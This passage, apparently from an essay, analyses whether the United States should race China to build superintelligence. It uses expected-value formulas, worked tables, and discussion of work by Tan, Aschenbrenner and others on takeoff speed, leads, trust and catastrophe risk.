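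The result of the example changes if extinction is worse than domination. If China were sure to keep control of its AI, a government that considered extinction more than twice as bad as domination would not build superintelligence. During the Second World War, some physicists considered whether an atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, later said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

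### Why the danger may grow with the prize

A fast takeoff would raise both $p$ and $c$, so they are best estimated together. It would make a short lead more likely to be decisive and leave less time to solve control problems. The next table keeps $r$ at 0.4, $D$ at 100 and $K$ at 150.

| Takeoff | $p$ | $c$ | Benefit of racing | Cost of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32 | 45 |
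| Slow | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 7.5 |

Racing isn't worthwhile in either case, but someone who took $p$ from the fast takeoff and $c$ from the slow one would compare a gain of 32 with a loss of 7.5 and conclude that it obviously was. Advocates of racing come close to making this mistake when they argue that an intelligence explosion would make a lead of a few months decisive, then discuss safety as if developers would have years to work on it.

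$p$ and $c$ need not rise together. A state might build a decisive lead slowly, though Katzke and Futerman think its rivals would probably have time to respond. Also, $c$ covers only the risk that racing adds, and a fast takeoff might be so dangerous anyway that one more racer would make little difference.

### If the rival will build it anyway

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns that last possibility into a formal case for expecting a race. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the AI is safe, $V$ the prize, $I$ the cost of deploying it, and $K$ the cost of a catastrophe as before. In a winner-take-all contest, deploying first is better than letting the rival do it if

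$$\pi V - (1-\pi)K - I > -(1-\pi)K$$

The catastrophe appears on both sides because it ruins everyone, whoever caused it. It therefore cancels, leaving $\pi V > I$.

For example, suppose that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and that the payoffs are 100 for winning the prize, −10 for deploying and −1,000 for a catastrophe. The expected value is −130 for deploying first and −200 for waiting while the other state deploys. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers both expected values by the same amount, so each state still prefers to go first.

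The pressure to race is even stronger if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If America believes that a Chinese system would be only 70% safe, waiting is worth −300, and racing seems to benefit everyone. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". Both governments can reason this way, although at most one can be right that it is safer.

The cancellation depends on the rival being just as quick and just as reckless if America waits, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero in the formula for $p$. But in Tan's own model, longer safety research makes the AI safer, so the result can flip if a rival under less pressure takes only a little more care. If American restraint gave China time to raise its chance of success from 80% to 88%, waiting would be worth −120, slightly better than deploying first.

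Tan contrasts this model with the one in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND report models states deciding whether to start a race, while Tan models states already in one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also suggests that accounting for the accumulated risks of AI could create conditions for cooperation.

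Much therefore depends on whether the race has already begun. Rendall and colleagues say there is still far less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling chips to China. On that evidence, Tan's model is more a warning about where a race could lead than a description of the present. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do in the hardest case, where it is certain that its rival will race regardless, though they fairly call that certainty unrealistic.

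### Whether a larger lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner replies in *Situational Awareness* that a country with a long lead can use part of it for safety. A simple timetable shows when this works.

Suppose America is 24 months from superintelligence at its present pace and China is 31 months away. If America doubles its speed, it arrives after 12 months and its lead grows from seven months to 19. But China still arrives after 31 months, so America has no more total time before China catches up. It only spends more of that time with very advanced AI and less of it getting there.

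That could still be useful. Some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and those models could help to solve them. But America would have rushed through the earlier stages, when mistakes were easier to correct. It would also have to stop once it got there, with the prize within reach.

If China responds by doubling its speed from the same day, it reaches superintelligence after 15.5 months. America's lead shrinks to 3.5 months, and the total time for safety work halves. Tighter security and chip controls could delay China without America speeding up.

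A long lead might also make the follower more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development, and reports that falling behind leads them to choose unsafe development. Unsafe play earns more points in every round, but the risk of losing everything builds up. Before allowing for that risk, two players who are always unsafe can expect 68 points, while two who are always safe can expect 59. Both would do better by playing safe once the risk passed about 13%. A game can't show how the Chinese government would behave, but the result is similar in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a leader that is far enough ahead may pause while the follower races.

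Finally, whoever holds the lead has to choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumes the American government will want a safety regime, and the present one has given little sign of wanting one.

### Whether restraint can be trusted

Another reply is that China would cheat. Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks no treaty could be enforced and that a country couldn't start building its own superintelligence once its rival had won.

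In a prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, because America would race even if it knew that China would hold back. Someone who says that America would gladly stop if it could trust China is describing a trust dilemma. The reply then amounts to claiming that $q$ is below the threshold, and the public evidence that China is not yet set on a race counts against that claim.

America's own choice also affects $q$. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing could persuade China that it has to race, which would make the advice to race self-fulfilling. If an American government raced because it put $q$ at 40%, its decision might lower $q$ to 10%, and the government would then seem to have been right from the start.

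The reply is stronger when restraint has to last. If China has a 95% chance of holding back in any one year, its chance of doing so for ten years in a row is about 60%, which is above one half but far below the eight ninths that America would need if being outrun were disastrous. This calculation is about right if a few months of secret work would be decisive, but too pessimistic if America could see a Chinese sprint early enough to respond, because America would then lose some time but not its independence. Aschenbrenner is right, at least, that restraint becomes harder to rely on as the lead needed for a decisive advantage gets shorter.

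### Whether a small chance is enough

Some advocates would say that $p$ doesn't need to be high, because permanent domination would be so terrible. The formula partly supports this. If $D$ were 1,000 and $K$ were still 150, racing would be the better choice once $p$ passed 3.75%.

But $K$ shouldn't stay at 150. Anyone who counts the loss of a nation's whole future when calculating $D$ has to count it in $K$ as well, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would end that future too. The size of the stakes then cancels, and only the ratio between the two losses matters. If they are equal, racing pays when

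$$p > \frac{c}{r}$$

With $r$ at 0.4, a 1% chance that superintelligence is decisive would justify racing only if racing added less than 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If racing added ten points, domination would have to be 25 times as bad as the catastrophe to justify racing. Someone might believe that about a permanent totalitarian state that tortured its subjects, but it is hard to believe about foreign rule in general when the catastrophe is everyone dying.

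A small $p$ is a much better reason for precautions that don't make a catastrophe more likely, such as the defences that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. If $c$ is close to zero, even a 1% chance of domination can justify a large effort to protect against it.
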